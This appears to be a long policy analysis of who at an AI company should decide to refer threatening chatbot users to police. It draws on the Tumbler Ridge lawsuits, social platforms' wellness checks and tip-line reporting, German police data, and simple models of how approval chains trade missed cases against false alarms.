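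The ruling of 3 December concerned only access to the chat logs. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI and Altman gave no compelling reason to keep them sealed, and that a "blanket" request was especially inappropriate when the press had already reported many of the conversations. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. Corley ordered that the documents be released on 8 December, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives, for which the parties must propose narrow redactions, CP24 reported.

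If the released logs include the conversations from June 2025, outsiders can judge whether a trained reader should have seen an attack coming. The logs won't show who at OpenAI made the decision. The plaintiffs would need internal messages and testimony to find that out, and they are unlikely to get them if the judge dismisses the suits.

### What a reporting law could require

As of October 2026, American law permitted emergency disclosure but did not require it, according to Cheon and colleagues. A reporting law would settle more cases in advance. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for reporting in Canada, and legislators might model such a law on the American duty to report child sexual abuse material.

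That model would work badly for threats, because two careful people may disagree about whether a user is dangerous. If legislators fined companies for missed cases but not for false alarms, companies would be safest reporting almost everyone who wrote something violent. Even under the existing duty, researchers have found that reports have quality problems and that police receive more than they can handle.

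A law could instead regulate how companies decide. It might require written criteria and a named person on duty with authority to call the police, and fine a company that had neither. An inspector could check for both, and a specialist's honest mistake would not put the company in breach. But a company could comply on paper and still decide badly.

### What a lawyer adds to a referral

TSPA notes that a company may need its lawyers' approval for referrals that the law doesn't require, and that the lawyers can approve each case or give a standing approval. For a standing approval, lawyers review the written criteria, the script and the list of data to send, and specialists may then refer any case that meets the criteria. The lawyers do much the same work under both options, but a standing approval lets them finish it well before anyone is in danger.

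Most legal questions about a referral don't depend on the individual user, so a lawyer can answer them in advance. These include which of the company's legal entities serves users in each country, whether a duty to report exists there, and which police force or national agency may receive the data. A specialist can then look up the answer in a minute.

Lawyers can also limit what the company hands over to the police. A frightened specialist may send everything, including months of conversations about the user's health and family. The company can prevent this by splitting the referral in two. The specialist first gives the police the threatening words, enough surrounding text to make sense of them and the details needed to find the user. If officers want more, a lawyer decides what to add or asks them for a warrant. This gives the lawyer control over the user's privacy without delaying the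 first call.

A record of good faith can follow a form that OpenAI's lawyers already use. Police who ask OpenAI for data in an emergency must describe the emergency, explain why they have no time to get a court order, specify the records they want and explain how those records would avert the danger. The company could require its own specialists to answer the same questions when they make a referral. A few sentences would be enough, and the answers would help the company if the user later sued.

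If a lawyer must approve each case, the company needs one on duty at all hours, which takes about five more full-time employees. A lawyer called at three in the morning also has to decide quickly, with no training in threat assessment. Some will approve whatever the specialist recommends, so their review adds expense and delay without changing the decision. Others will refuse when they feel unsure, and then nobody will tell the police.

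Involving lawyers can also make a decision harder to examine. American courts generally protect confidential communications in which a company seeks legal advice, so a company that routes every referral through its legal department may later try to withhold much of the discussion. The specialist should therefore record the reasons for a decision in an ordinary operational file, and any legal advice should go in a separate one.

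### Liability can push either way

People often complain that lawyers will put the company's interests before everyone else's. The worry is fair, but it's hard to predict which decision would serve those interests.

A user whom the company wrongly refers can sue over privacy, arguing that no emergency existed or that the company sent far more than it needed to. Such a claim would often be hard to win, because the Stored Communications Act allows for honest mistakes and companies' terms give them broad permission to disclose. Anthropic's terms, for example, let it report a user's inputs and outputs at its "sole discretion", as Cheon and colleagues found. Few people will want to sue if the message that led police to visit them would be read out in court.

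A decision not to refer a user carries little legal risk until the user attacks someone, and then it may become the main evidence against the company. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely heavily on the claim that staff recommended a referral and others refused. Their suits would be much weaker if nobody had written down or discussed the recommendation. A lawyer who thinks only about liability might therefore conclude that staff should put fewer doubts in writing. That would seriously harm safety, because the next person to review the user would not know about those doubts.

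The break-even rule for referrals shows how far liability could move the threshold. Suppose a lawyer counts only legal costs, with C as the expected cost of a false alarm and H as the cost of the lawsuits that follow an attack the company failed to report. The original rule included q, the chance that a referral prevents the attack. Here q drops out, because a company that has called the police has largely protected itself even if the officers do nothing. The lawyer would then advise a referral when

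**p > C/(C + H)**

If lawsuits after an attack cost 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. That is roughly a thirtieth of the 0.33% in the earlier example, and the company would send police to a great many harmless people. If the courts accept OpenAI's argument that it owes no duty, H falls almost to zero and the threshold rises almost to 100%, so the lawyer would advise against nearly every referral.

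In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's lawyers stressed privacy when staff debated whether to report violent users. With 41 lawsuits pending, lawyers at any AI company now have a strong reason to favour reporting. One ruling in California could reverse that again, even though the users would be just as dangerous as before. If a company wants to change its reporting threshold after a ruling, it should rewrite the criteria openly instead of doing it through a series of private approvals.

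For most referrals, standing approval is better than a lawyer's signature on each one. Specialists should be able to call a lawyer for advice without having to wait for an answer. It makes sense to let a lawyer block a referral in a short list of situations where the legal question depends on the case, such as when the user lives in a country whose police might torture him, because the lawyer may know something that changes the right decision. If the lawyer doesn't respond within the specialist's hour, the specialist should take the case to a large agency such as the FBI, as TSPA suggests.

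### The case for executives, and against

Executives have a better claim to authority than their critics usually allow. The public holds them responsible whether or not they made the decision. Altman signed the apology to Tumbler Ridge and is a defendant in the lawsuits. It seems unfair to blame someone for a decision that only another person had the power to make. Executives can also consider things that a specialist can't see from one conversation, which may include that users are confiding less since the company began calling the police, or that a police force has complained about useless reports.

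A specialist on a moderate salary may also have to live with having chosen not to escalate a user who later committed murder, and some specialists would be relieved if a senior person took responsibility for the decision.

But executives mostly know about referrals in general, and they can act on that knowledge by changing the criteria, the budget or the people on the rota. Faced with one user, an executive has usually read less of the conversation than the specialist has and seen far fewer like it. Lior doubts that even trained therapists can reliably predict violence, but the school studies suggest that a specialist would still do better than an executive, since trained teams could tell serious threats from transient ones. Nobody has published a similar result for executives.

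Concern about publicity, like concern about liability, can push executives toward or against referring a user to the police. Before Tumbler Ridge, the embarrassing headline was that OpenAI reported private conversations to the police, but now it is that a company knew about a killer and kept quiet. An executive who remembers the second headline may refer users whom the specialist thinks harmless, and nobody outside the company will notice because false alarms seldom reach the news.

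An executive can relieve much of the specialist's burden without taking over the decision. The company can promise in writing to defend anyone who followed the criteria, to pay for a lawyer if they have to testify, and never to name them to the press. These promises would probably reassure a specialist more than having a superior who might overrule them.

### Policy and communications staff

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled the investigators, which the company disputes. Still, people who manage a company's political relationships have knowledge that can help with a referral. They may know which official to call in a foreign ministry, or whether a provincial police force prefers to hear from the company directly. O'Leary, who works in policy, promised to arrange direct contacts with Canadian police.

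Policy staff can do all of this without knowing about any particular user. They can build the list of contacts in advance and keep it up to date, and the specialist can use it at night without waking them. If policy staff take part in the decision itself, they may start to consider whether a government that the company is lobbying would be more annoyed by a referral or by silence, which has no bearing on whether the user is going to hurt someone.

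Communications staff have even less to contribute before a decision. They know how a choice will look, but a specialist who hears that a case "could be a bad story" will find it hard to forget. Communications staff need to know about a referral once the company has made it, because reporters may call within hours of an arrest.

Keeping these teams out also protects the company. Kwon has denied that political and public relations considerations influence OpenAI's referrals, but outsiders cannot check that denial. A written rule barring those teams from undecided cases, and a log of everyone who opened the file, would be more convincing.

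### Being informed and being able to block

An executive who only has a right to be informed can still influence a decision if the notice arrives before the specialist acts. A specialist who writes "I plan to call the police in ten minutes" has in effect asked for permission, and many would wait for a reply. The specialist should therefore notify the executive after the call. If the specialist decides against a referral in a serious case, the executive can receive the notice once a second specialist has agreed.

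In a less urgent case, an executive who thinks a referral is a mistake can ask another specialist to read the conversation, as any reviewer can, but must give a reason that goes into the file. This gives executives a chance to catch an error without letting them overrule others by rank. In an urgent case, reading the conversation properly would probably delay the referral, so executives can't block it, even though they may sometimes see a terrible mistake.

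Suppose a man who threatened his supervisor has just asked when the car park empties, and the specialist refers him to the police at nine in the evening. An executive reads about the referral at eight the next morning and thinks it was absurd, and another specialist reviews the conversation and agrees. The company can then tell the police that the referral was a mistake, and if the criteria led to it, the executive can have them rewritten for later cases. By then, the man may have had an unpleasant visit from two officers. But if the executive could have blocked the referral, the specialist would have spent that evening waiting for an answer, and the police would not have known about the man.

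## What social platforms' referrals to police show

Social platforms were sending police to users' homes years before chatbot companies had to decide whether to do so, and at Facebook a trained reviewer could make that decision. The platforms have published little about whether their staff pick the right users. Researchers and officials have learned more about what happens after a report leaves the company, when a good decision can easily have no effect.

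### Facebook's wellness checks

In 2017 Facebook began using software to find posts and live videos by people who might be about to kill themselves. In urgent cases, staff asked local emergency services to visit the person (a "wellness check"). The software led to more than 100 checks in one month, according to Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017).

According to Facebook (2018), a trained member of its Community Operations team reviewed each case, whether it came from the software or from a worried friend. This reviewer could contact the police, and Facebook had trained teams with experience in law enforcement and crisis response for urgent cases (Advisory Board, 2019, summarising a New York Times article). This is close to the on-call specialist arrangement. None of these descriptions mentions a lawyer or manager who had to approve the call, although none rules it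 out. Meta, Facebook's parent company, now gives less detail. Its *Suicide prevention* says the same team reviews users' reports, but describes the last step only as "we alert first responders".

The number of checks has grown, but the counts are hard to compare. In September 2018 Facebook said the software had led to "over 1,000" checks since the previous year. Two months later its head of safety, Antigone Davis, gave a figure of 3,500 for the past year, or about ten a day, in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). The September figure was probably out of date. The 3,500 excluded checks that began with a user's report, and it excluded Europe, where Facebook had not deployed the software. The 19,000 referrals that Meta (2026) counted for 2025 come to about 52 a day, but they cover Instagram as well as Facebook, and Meta does not separate cases found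 by software from those reported by users, so some of the apparent growth may come from counting more kinds of case.

These figures also count requests for help whether or not the person needed it, so a check on someone quoting a song counts as much as one that saved a life. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* found no public research on the accuracy or effectiveness of Facebook's checks, and little information about what a check involves, such as whether the company shares the user's location. The New York Times reviewed four police reports and found signs that the programme did not always work as intended, but four reports are too few to estimate an error rate.

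The checks can also do harm. Police seem to carry them out, and critics accused Facebook of ignoring anti-Black racism in the United States when it designed the scheme. Cheon and colleagues cite warnings in earlier research that automated suicide detection can lead to confrontations with police or needless involuntary hospital stays. One critic told The Daily Dot that some people with serious mental illness already have a distorted sense of reality, and learning that strangers watch them and call the police could be "really, really damaging". The critic added that a friend who comments on a worrying post is probably there to listen, so police may interrupt the help the person wanted.

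Facebook's experience shows that reviewers can make dozens of these decisions a day without an executive approving each one, but it can't show that they decide well. A wellness check is also easier to justify than a referral over a threat to someone else, because the check is meant to help the user and doesn't normally start a criminal case.

### Requests from police are a separate matter

Transparency reports often include large "emergency" figures, which mostly count requests that police sent to the company. Snap, which runs Snapchat, received 2,859 emergency requests from American authorities in the first half of 2025 and handed over some data in 68.2% of cases, according to its *Government Requests and Intellectual Property Takedown Notices*. Across all the countries Snap lists, the total was about 11,200, or 62 a day. OpenAI received only 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

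In all these cases, the police already suspected someone was in danger. Company staff had to judge whether the request was genuine and whether the emergency was serious enough to hand over data without a court order. Lawyers are well suited to those judgments, but their role in approving such requests doesn't justify giving them a veto over referrals, where only the company knows about the threat.

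A stalker could pose as a detective to get a victim's address. Snap checks that a request comes from a legitimate agency. The chat service Discord takes emergency requests through a portal that approves only government email addresses, according to its *How We Enforce Rules*.

Companies sometimes refuse government requests for user information. *Government information requests*, a report by Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, covers the first half of 2024 and describes two refusals to the FBI. One user had threatened to kill Zionists, but the company judged the threat general and hyperbolic, with no specific target, date, place or means. Another had idolised the Columbine school shooters and expressed a possible wish to commit a school shooting, but the company saw too little evidence of immediate danger. Automattic does not say who made either decision. Its test looks much like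 OpenAI's old one, but its refusals had milder consequences because the FBI had already seen the posts and could still seek a court order. When a chatbot company decides against a referral, the police usually don't know there is anything to request.

There are fewer figures for referrals that platforms start themselves. Snap's safety teams can notify emergency services about a user in distress, but Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives no count of these notices. It gives only the number of times the teams shared suicide resources, which was 38,503 in the second half of 2025.

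Members of Discord's trust and safety team review users' reports and can respond by reporting someone to the police. Discord also informs European authorities when it finds terrorist content that involves an imminent threat to life. Its *EU Terrorist Content Online Regulation Transparency Report* (2026) describes both practices for 2025 but doesn't specify how often either occurred or whether a reviewer needs approval to report someone.

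| Platform and period | Number | What the number includes | Who made the first contact | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, year to November 2018 | 3,500 | suicide cases found by software, outside Europe | the company | trained reviewers |
| Meta, 2025 | over 19,000 | suicide risk in Facebook and Instagram posts | the company | not stated for this figure |
| Snap, January to June 2025 | about 11,200 | emergency requests for data | police | not stated |
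| Discord, 2025 | not given | terrorist content with an imminent threat to life | the company | trust and safety staff review; final approval not stated |

Snap reports that in the second half of 2025 it took a median of eight minutes to act on threats and violence detected by its software, and one minute when a user reported them. But these times only cover the period until Snap acts on the content or the account. If a company removed a threat within a minute but didn't call the police until the next morning, the published figure wouldn't show the delay.

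### What reaches the German police

Germany offers rare data on the referrals police receive. In Germany, companies send notices under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act mainly to the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), the federal criminal police. The BKA received 1,789 notices between October 2023 and December 2024, according to the federal government's report to parliament, *Bericht über die Art und Anzahl der dem Bundeskriminalamt gemeldeten Straftaten*.

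Only 95 of the notices came from the very large platforms and search engines, while Knuddels, a German chat site, sent 752. The government suspects that the very large companies are not fully meeting their duty, but concedes that the law is vague about which crimes count. It also acknowledges that companies may send notices to other authorities, so the BKA's total is incomplete. The total also excludes more than 250,000 reports of sexual violence against minors that reached the BKA through the American tip line for child abuse.

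Few of the notices concerned a planned killing. Police found 1,253 of them relevant to a crime, including 1,055 about sexual offences, 62 about offences against personal freedom and 7 about offences against life. Another 18 were about suicide, which is not a crime in Germany, but the BKA accepts such notices.

In 2024 police judged 71% of the 1,773 notices relevant to their work. They could identify the responsible local force in 64%, a figure that fits the published numbers only if the government calculated it from the relevant notices alone. If so, about 807 notices, or 46% of the total, were both relevant and possible to assign to a local force. The government largely blames the way companies wrote the notices, some of which lacked information police need.

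When fewer referrals reach the right police force, a user must pose a higher risk for a referral to be worth making. The break-even risk of 0.33% assumed that a referral had a 0.3 chance of preventing an attack. If only 64% of referrals reach the right force, that chance falls to about 0.19 and the break-even risk rises to 0.52%. German notices about sexual offences are a rough guide to threats from chatbot users, but a company that is bad at reaching the right force will still lead police to visit more harmless people for every attack it prevents.

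It can also be hard to identify which country's authorities to notify. The EU asked companies and others for good practice on this between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026). By then, the duty to notify them had applied to the largest platforms for more than two years.

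### The American tip line for child abuse

NCMEC, the clearing house for child abuse reports, runs the CyberTipline. According to Lawfare, NCMEC sends most American reports to one of dozens of regional task forces, which may close a report, investigate it or pass it to local police. A report therefore has to pass through at least two organisations after the company's own reviewers.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* summarises a 2024 study for which researchers interviewed 66 people from industry, police and civil society and spent three days at NCMEC. Many interviewees called NCMEC's tip line enormously valuable, and it has led to rescues and prosecutions. But police receive far more reports than they can investigate. Shelby Grossman, one of the researchers, said in Stanford Law School's *Stanford Internet Observatory's CyberTipline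 Report* that specialists already knew this. The study's new finding was that officers also can't tell which reports to investigate first.

A police officer might have two reports, each about a person who uploaded one illegal image. Investigating one would lead nowhere, while investigating the other would uncover a child whom the uploader is still abusing, but the officer can't tell from the reports which is which. If the officer can investigate only one that week, it makes no difference how quickly the company sent the other.

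Some of this is unavoidable because the company may not know any more than it reported, but much of it could be prevented. The researchers found that many companies left out useful fields in the reporting form, and that staff left before they could pass on what they had learned. They also found that executives were sometimes unwilling to assign engineers to fix the software, a decision that can spoil thousands of reports even when the executive has no say over any single case.

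Tip line reports are also harder for police to use when nobody at the company has viewed the material. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that police need a warrant to open a reported file unless the company had already viewed it. Companies often send files that only software has checked, or forget to record that somebody looked, and officers then have to apply for a warrant before they can see what was reported. A chatbot company can avoid a similar dispute with little extra work by having a reviewer read every message it sends to police and recording that in the referral.

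When the study came out, companies had to preserve reported material for only 90 days, and it was often gone by the time police asked for more. The REPORT Act extended the period to a year soon afterwards. It also required companies to report child sex trafficking, grooming and enticement, according to Axios' *Blackburn presses Big Tech on REPORT Act compliance* (2025). These cases often depend on what somebody wrote, and the early results were poor. NCMEC found consistency and quality problems with nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports about enticement and trafficking in 2025, and police could not pursue many of them.

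### Fast reports that nobody could use

NCMEC gave that assessment to Senator Chuck Grassley, who published it in April 2026 with similar complaints about seven other companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee describes the details in *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) and the companies' later changes in *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

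| Company | Reports in 2025 | What was wrong | What changed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | none had usable location or suspect information | human review before reporting; false positives retracted |
| xAI | over 135,000 | police could not act on more than 90% as first sent | all earlier reports sent again with user details |
| Grindr | over 111,000 | only 4% gave any location | about 7,000 sent again, 54,000 more promised |
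| Snapchat | about 752,000 | over 80% of those with police feedback were unusable | more chat history and clearer notes |

When Amazon's staff eventually examined its reports, they found that 99.6% were false positives and only 4,376 contained real abuse material. The detections came from material on the public web, not from customers' conversations, so the rate is not an estimate of how often chatbot flags are wrong. It does show how much work falls on the people who receive reports when nobody reviews them first. If they spent even one minute on each report, the false ones would have taken about 18,000 hours.

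The case of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, reflects better on executives. NCMEC met xAI's staff about the missing user details but made no progress until it went to X Corp., a related company. After X Corp. intervened, xAI resent every past report. Senior managers were useful here because they could fix the process for all users at once without having to judge any one of them.

Discord's failure was the closest to what might happen with a chatbot referral. It sometimes sent chat logs without location or account information for the people in them. Discord's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that it filed 518,399 reports between March 2025 and March 2026, and that about a third contained no photo or video. A reviewer may have judged the messages in such a report correctly, but police could not act on them until they knew who had written them.

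NCMEC told Grassley in August 2026 that all the companies had significantly improved their reporting. This is credible because NCMEC had severely criticised them only a few months earlier, but NCMEC has not published updated figures for the share of each company's reports that are usable. Fewer reports can be a good sign. Snap (2026) says that after talks with NCMEC began in May 2024, Snapchat's enticement reports fell by more than half and the remaining ones became more robust. Some of the missing reports had moved to other categories.

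NCMEC also found 11 occasions in 2025 when Meta failed to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts. Staff or systems handling reports about sexual exploitation apparently missed a more urgent danger in the same cases. Meta has since updated its training and its escalation rules for these cases.

### Two tips before the Parkland shooting

In February 2018 a 19-year-old man killed 17 people at his former high school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI had received two tips about him.

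In September 2017 a man in Mississippi told the FBI about a YouTube comment in which a user with the gunman's name wrote that he was going to become a professional school shooter. Agents did not identify the user and closed the matter. Google, which owns YouTube, held account data that might have identified him, but the tip came from a member of the public who had only the comment.

In January 2018 a person close to the gunman called the FBI's national tip line. The caller knew his name and described his guns, his wish to kill people and his disturbing posts. The employee who took the call closed the tip after speaking to a supervisor, and nobody told the FBI's Miami office. After the attack the FBI admitted that staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and sent it to Miami.

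Account data from Google might have let the FBI act on the YouTube tip. A better report would hardly have helped the January caller, who gave the FBI almost everything it needed, because staff there mishandled the tip. An AI company that sends a referral to the FBI therefore can't be sure that an officer near the user will hear of it. The specialist should ask which local force has the case and call again if nobody can answer.

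Delays at the agency that receives a referral can also outweigh the time saved by a faster internal decision. Suppose a specialist takes 20 minutes to decide to refer a user, and a review board would have taken 20 hours. If the referral then waits three days in a national agency's queue, local police receive it after about 72 hours with the specialist and 92 with the board. The specialist was still the better choice, but calling the right police station would have saved more time than changing who decides.

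### What police need in a referral

The BKA publishes the fields it wants companies to fill in, and they are a good starting point for a referral anywhere. The first is whether someone's life or safety is at risk and harm is reasonably likely in the foreseeable future. That answer would have helped the officer who had two identical reports. The other fields cover the content itself, the internet address and exact time of the upload, and the user's name, date of birth, telephone number, email address and most recent activity. The form also includes a reference number, so that when an officer calls back, the person who answers can find the case.

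Several of these seemingly minor details determine whether police can find anyone. Mobile networks often share one internet address among many customers, so investigators may need the port number and the exact time to identify the customer. The BKA asks for both the internet address used at registration and the most recent one, because a user who signed up at university may now live in another city. The Stanford researchers also advise companies to explain what each recorded time refers to and to include what they know about the victim.

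In the invented case of the man who lost his job, a useful referral would give police his exact words, the question he asked about the car park an hour earlier, the supervisor's name and workplace if the drafts contained them, and the man's own name and latest location. It would also make clear that he had not mentioned a weapon and that the company doesn't know whether he owns one. From a vague referral, police would learn only that a user had threatened a former colleague. The specialist probably needs ten more minutes to put together the useful version, and should take that time unless the man already seems to be on his way.

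The referral may have to reach more than one police force. If the man lives in one county and the supervisor works in another, police near his home can visit him while police near the office watch the car park. When the Oklahoma man threatened to come to Anthropic's office, the company reported him to the San Francisco police, who were well placed to protect the building but could not easily visit him at home.

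The channel also has to suit the urgency. The BKA warns companies not to use its portal for emergencies and to call 110, the German police number, instead. A specialist could fill in every field correctly and still report an urgent threat where officers do not expect one.

### What a direct contact changes

Companies that make many referrals usually have a named contact in law enforcement who can direct a report to the right place, according to TSPA. This saves the specialist from searching for a police station at night. It also helps the police, because an unexpected call from someone claiming to work for OpenAI might be a hoax meant to send armed officers to an innocent person's home. A contact who recognises the caller can settle that at once.

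The longer-term benefit is feedback, without which a specialist may repeat the same mistake for years. Snapchat's enticement reports improved after NCMEC explained what it needed, and an AI company could similarly learn from officers which referrals were useful and which they closed for lack of an address.

Having a contact doesn't give a small police force more officers, though, and reports sent to one person at a national agency can be delayed there. TSPA cautions that nothing replaces the ability of local police to deal with an imminent threat. A company should therefore have more than one contact, and call local police directly when someone could be hurt within hours.

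American companies also have to be careful about what they let a contact ask for. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that NCMEC is a government body or agent. If NCMEC told companies what to look for, their searches might count as government searches that needed a warrant, and courts could exclude the evidence. The Stanford researchers say NCMEC is therefore reluctant even to put its best practices in writing. A detective who asked OpenAI to watch certain users would create a similar risk. Police can explain where to send a referral and what it should contain, but the company should decide whom to refer.

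### From public posts to private chats

Social platforms' lessons about delivering referrals to police apply almost unchanged to chatbots, since an officer needs a name and an address wherever the threat appeared, but their lessons about finding and judging dangerous users apply less well.

On a social platform, other users detect many of the threats. Snap took action over threats and violence 197,967 times in the second half of 2025, and about 78% of those actions followed a user's report. User reports are often unreliable, and only about one in seven of the 1.1 million reports of threats or violence led to any action. But users can catch what the software misses, and someone who sees a frightening post can call the police without waiting for the platform. TSPA encourages companies to tell users to do so.

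Nobody outside the company sees a conversation with ChatGPT or Claude unless the user shows it to them. If the software misses a danger or a reviewer dismisses it, a friend or classmate is unlikely to correct the mistake. A chatbot company therefore needs stronger safeguards against wrong dismissals than a social platform does, and has more reason to let a reviewer who disagrees request a second review.

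The same words may mean something different in a chatbot conversation than in a public post. A public threat can frighten its target even if the writer never intended to act, and a platform's reviewers can see whether friends treated it as a joke. A chatbot user has no audience to impress or scare, and may be drafting fiction, venting or keeping a diary. But people may also tell a chatbot things they would never post, so a plan described there could be better evidence than a public boast. Nobody has published a comparison that would settle which better predicts violence.

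Privacy also matters more with private chats than with public posts. Cheon and colleagues leave public posts and tips from other users out of their analysis of referrals because those cases begin with something written for others to read or with somebody else's complaint. When police visit a person over a private chat, they may reveal thoughts that the person had told no one. Meta will have to deal with this as it extends its suicide referrals from posts to conversations with Meta AI. Its record with posts does not prove that the same reviewers and threshold will work for those conversations.

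The gunman who killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022 used Discord almost as someone might use a chatbot. For months he logged his plans on a private server that nobody else could see, and he invited a small group to read the log about half an hour before the attack. The New York attorney general investigated the platforms' role and published the findings that October. Discord's reviewers had no user report to act on while he was writing, and other people could have made one only shortly before the shooting.

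## How the order of approvals changes missed cases, false alarms and delay

Requiring a lawyer or executive to approve each referral reduces false alarms and increases missed cases, because the approver can only block referrals. The size of each effect depends on how accurate the people involved are, whether they make the same mistakes and how quickly they answer.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models two ways of combining the judgments of people who sometimes err. In a hierarchy, an investment project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy any one person can approve it. The same reasoning applies to referrals, where a missed case corresponds to rejecting a good project and a false alarm to accepting a bad one.

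### A thousand cases under four rules

Suppose first reviewers have escalated 1,000 cases, and 2 of those users are planning an attack. Each person who then judges a case recognises a real plan 80% of the time and mistakes 5% of harmless users for attackers. These rates are invented, and the example assumes for now that everyone judges independently.

Let x be the chance that one person favours a referral, which is 0.8 for a real plan and 0.05 for a harmless user. If two people must both agree, the chance of a referral is x². If either may refer, it is 1 minus the chance that both say no, or 1 − (1 − x)², which simplifies to x(2 − x). If a majority of three must agree, it is the chance of exactly two votes in favour plus the chance of three, or 3x²(1 − x) + x³.

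The expected results depend on how many reviewers must agree. For example, if each reviewer independently flags 80% of real plans and 5% of harmless users, two reviewers who must agree will, on average, catch 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 of 2 real plans and wrongly refer 998 × 0.05², or about 2.5, of 998 harmless users.

| Rule | Real plans caught | Missed cases | False alarms | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
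| One person decides | 1.60 | 0.40 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Two must both agree | 1.28 | 0.72 | 2.5 | about 1,050 |
| Either of two may refer | 1.92 | 0.08 | 97 | about 1,950 |
| Majority of three | 1.79 | 0.21 | 7 | 3,000 |

The on-call specialist acts as the single decider. Requiring legal sign-off means that the specialist and the legal team must both agree. Executive approval works the same way if the executive sees only the cases that the specialist recommends, but an executive who read all 1,000 cases would be a single decider with an adviser. A review board works roughly like a majority vote of three, although a chair who decides after hearing the others may not follow the majority.

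Legal sign-off adds few extra readings because the lawyer sees only the 50 or so cases that the specialist wants to refer. The lawyer prevents about 47 false alarms, but 0.32 more real plans go unreported, which works out to about 148 fewer false alarms for each additional missed case. If referring a real plan prevents an attack three times in ten, there are about 490 fewer false alarms for each attack that the police would otherwise have prevented. By this measure, legal sign-off is worthwhile only if an attack is less than about 490 times as bad as a false alarm.

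Which rule is better depends on the cases where two people disagree because, as Sah and Stiglitz pointed out, a hierarchy rejects all of them and a polyarchy accepts all of them. Here, the two people would disagree on about 95 cases, with an expected 0.64 real plans among them, or 1 in 149. That is about twice the break-even risk of 0.33% in the earlier example, so the company would do better to refer all these cases than to dismiss them.

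It could do better still by having someone look at them again. Suppose a specialist may refer a user alone but needs a colleague's agreement to dismiss a case, and the chair of the board settles any disagreement. If all three are equally accurate, they catch 1.86 real plans with 52 false alarms. That is 0.26 more plans than one specialist catches, with only about two more false alarms. It also takes nearly twice as many readings, which is a reason to require the colleague's agreement only in serious cases. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that earlier research found such in-between structures can achieve error rates that neither a pure hierarchy nor a pure polyarchy can, but only by consulting more people.

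### When reviewers make the same mistakes

All these figures are based on the assumption that each person's mistakes are independent of the others'. That is unlikely if the lawyer reads the specialist's summary. If the summary leaves out that the user was quoting a song, both will probably see a threat.

Suppose that in half of all cases everyone reacts to the same misleading or revealing detail and gives the same answer, while in the other half they judge independently. The results then fall midway between those for independent reviewers and those for one person:

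| Rule | Independent judgments | Same answer in half of cases | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two must both agree | 1.28 caught, 2.5 false alarms | 1.44 caught, 26 false alarms | 1.60 caught, 50 false alarms |
| Either of two may refer | 1.92 caught, 97 false alarms | 1.76 caught, 74 false alarms | 1.60 caught, 50 false alarms |
| Majority of three | 1.79 caught, 7 false alarms | 1.70 caught, 29 false alarms | 1.60 caught, 50 false alarms |

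If two approvers share half of their answers, the second allows ten times as many false alarms as the simple model predicts. Nobody has published how much the answers of people who review chatbot conversations overlap. Breast screening is a good comparison because two radiologists often read the same scan without seeing each other's decision, and researchers later learn who had cancer.

*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports on such pairs in England. Among 85,008 women at their first screening who did not have cancer, the first reader wanted to recall 7,517 for more tests and the second 6,878. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have wanted to recall about 608 of the same women, but the actual number was 4,492. The second reader therefore repeated about 60% of the first reader's false alarms,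 slightly more than the 53% in the half-shared model.

The two readers also often missed the same cancers. Both failed to recall 461 of the 1,279 women with cancer, compared with about 217 expected if their mistakes had been independent. The count included cancers found up to the next screening, so some were probably invisible on the first scan. Similarly, extra reviewers can't detect a plan that a user never typed into the chatbot.

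When reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, letting any one of them escalate (a polyarchy) adds fewer false alarms but also catches fewer of the cases the others miss. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, adding a second radiologist who could also recall women raised the number of cancers found in 99,013 screenings from 616 to 698. False alarms rose 23%, from 2,312 to 2,842, but would have nearly doubled if the two radiologists' mistakes had been independent.

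Making the group larger doesn't solve this. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for how many independent people a panel is worth when its members share biases:

**independent equivalent = k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]**

Here k is the number of members and ρ is the correlation between their biases. Twelve people with a correlation of 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent people. Their random errors still cancel out, so the panel's answers become more consistent but not much less biased. Five board members with a correlation of 0.5 would do about as well as 1.7 independent people. A company gains more by having each member read the conversation before the specialist's summary than by adding members.

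The same problem arises when a company has several AI models vote on a case before a person sees it. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Asking one model three times and taking the majority barely helped, since it usually repeated its mistakes. Errors by models from different families had correlations of about 0.6. In a simplified version of their model, if each judge alone misses 20% of real plans, a majority vote among infinitely many judges with that correlation would still miss about 14%. None of the tasks involved threats, so the correlations could be higher or lower when models assess dangerous users.

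### A final approver with a different threshold

So far, we have assumed that everyone is equally willing to refer a user. Suppose instead that an executive approves referrals only in the most blatant cases. Of the cases the specialist recommends, the executive approves 40% of the real plans and 1% of the harmless ones. Together they catch an average of 0.64 of the 2 real plans and raise about 0.5 false alarms.

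More skilled specialists would help much less if the strict executive had to approve each referral. If training raised a specialist's recognition of real plans from 80% to 95%, a specialist deciding alone would catch 0.30 more of them. With the executive's approval required, the gain would be only 0.12, because the executive would turn down most of the extra cases. The executive also couldn't escalate a case that the specialist had dismissed, because the executive would never see it.

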